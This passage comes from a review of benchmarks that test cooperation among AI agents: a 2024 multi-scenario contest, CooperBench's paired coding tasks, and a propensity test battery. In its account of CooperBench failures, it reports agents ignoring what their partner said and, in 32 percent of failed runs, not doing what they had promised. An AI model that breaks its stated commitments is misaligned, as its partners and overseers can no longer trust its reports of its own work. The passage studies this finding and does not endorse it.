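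This avoids comparing different players' utilities, but the designers must decide what counts as cooperation. In one setting, workers can strike together for higher wages, and striking counts as the cooperative choice even though the boss has to pay for it. Where agents disagree about what is fair, as in the bargaining problems of Stastny and colleagues, an agent with a reasonable standard that the designers didn't anticipate could get a low score.

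Smith and colleagues ran the test as a contest in 2024. Twenty-five teams submitted agents for five settings: haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends, a labour dispute, an alliance between villages and a reality show built around games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The final round used scenarios the teams hadn't seen. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline agent. Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

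All the agents ran on Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model that the organisers chose partly for its low cost. Some failures came from the model producing irrelevant text, and several teams reported much better scores on the practice scenarios. So the contest is better evidence that the protocol can separate good agents from bad ones than evidence of how well current models cooperate.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on 652 programming tasks. In each task, two agents have to add different features to the same software. The features are compatible, but the agents usually have to edit overlapping code. The agents can message each other but can't see each other's work until the end, when the researchers merge the two versions and test both features. Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half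 as often as a single agent adding both features.

Both agents have the same goal, a merged program that works, so this is a failure of capability, like that of the football robots that get in each other's way. Making each agent put more weight on the other's payoff wouldn't help. Messages took up as much as 20 percent of the agents' steps and reduced clashes between edits, but didn't significantly raise the success rate. The agents agreed on who would edit which lines but often failed to agree on what the code should do.

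The researchers read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42 percent, an agent ignored what its partner had clearly said it was doing. In 32 percent, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in the remaining 26 percent communication broke down, for example because a question went unanswered. Broken promises are especially concerning for proposals that have AI negotiators make commitments to each other. The test is harsher than most human teamwork, though, because programmers can normally look at a colleague's code. Both leading models also date from 2025.

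Neither benchmark distinguishes an agent that can't cooperate from one that isn't inclined to. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides test questions for 28 tendencies, each on a scale from −3 to +3. Cooperativeness is a preference for joint outcomes, competitiveness a preference for doing better than others, and altruism a concern for others' gains. Baumann's cooperation weight is closest to altruism. An agent can be both cooperative and competitive, like a player in a team sport.

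Each question has an interval on the scale, and an agent that falls within it should choose the correct answer. An agent's pattern of right and wrong answers then shows where it falls on the scale. All the intervals in the question bank include 0, so a perfectly neutral agent would get every question right, and a strong lean towards cooperation counts as a bias, just like a strong lean away from it. That suits a measure of tendencies, but it makes the number of correct answers a poor measure of how cooperative an agent is.

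GPT-4o wrote the questions, and GPT-5.1 estimated their intervals without seeing the intended ones. The estimated and intended intervals matched exactly for 30.5 percent of the questions and were within one point at both ends for 83.2 percent. This comparison tests the quality of the questions and doesn't measure how cooperative any AI system is.
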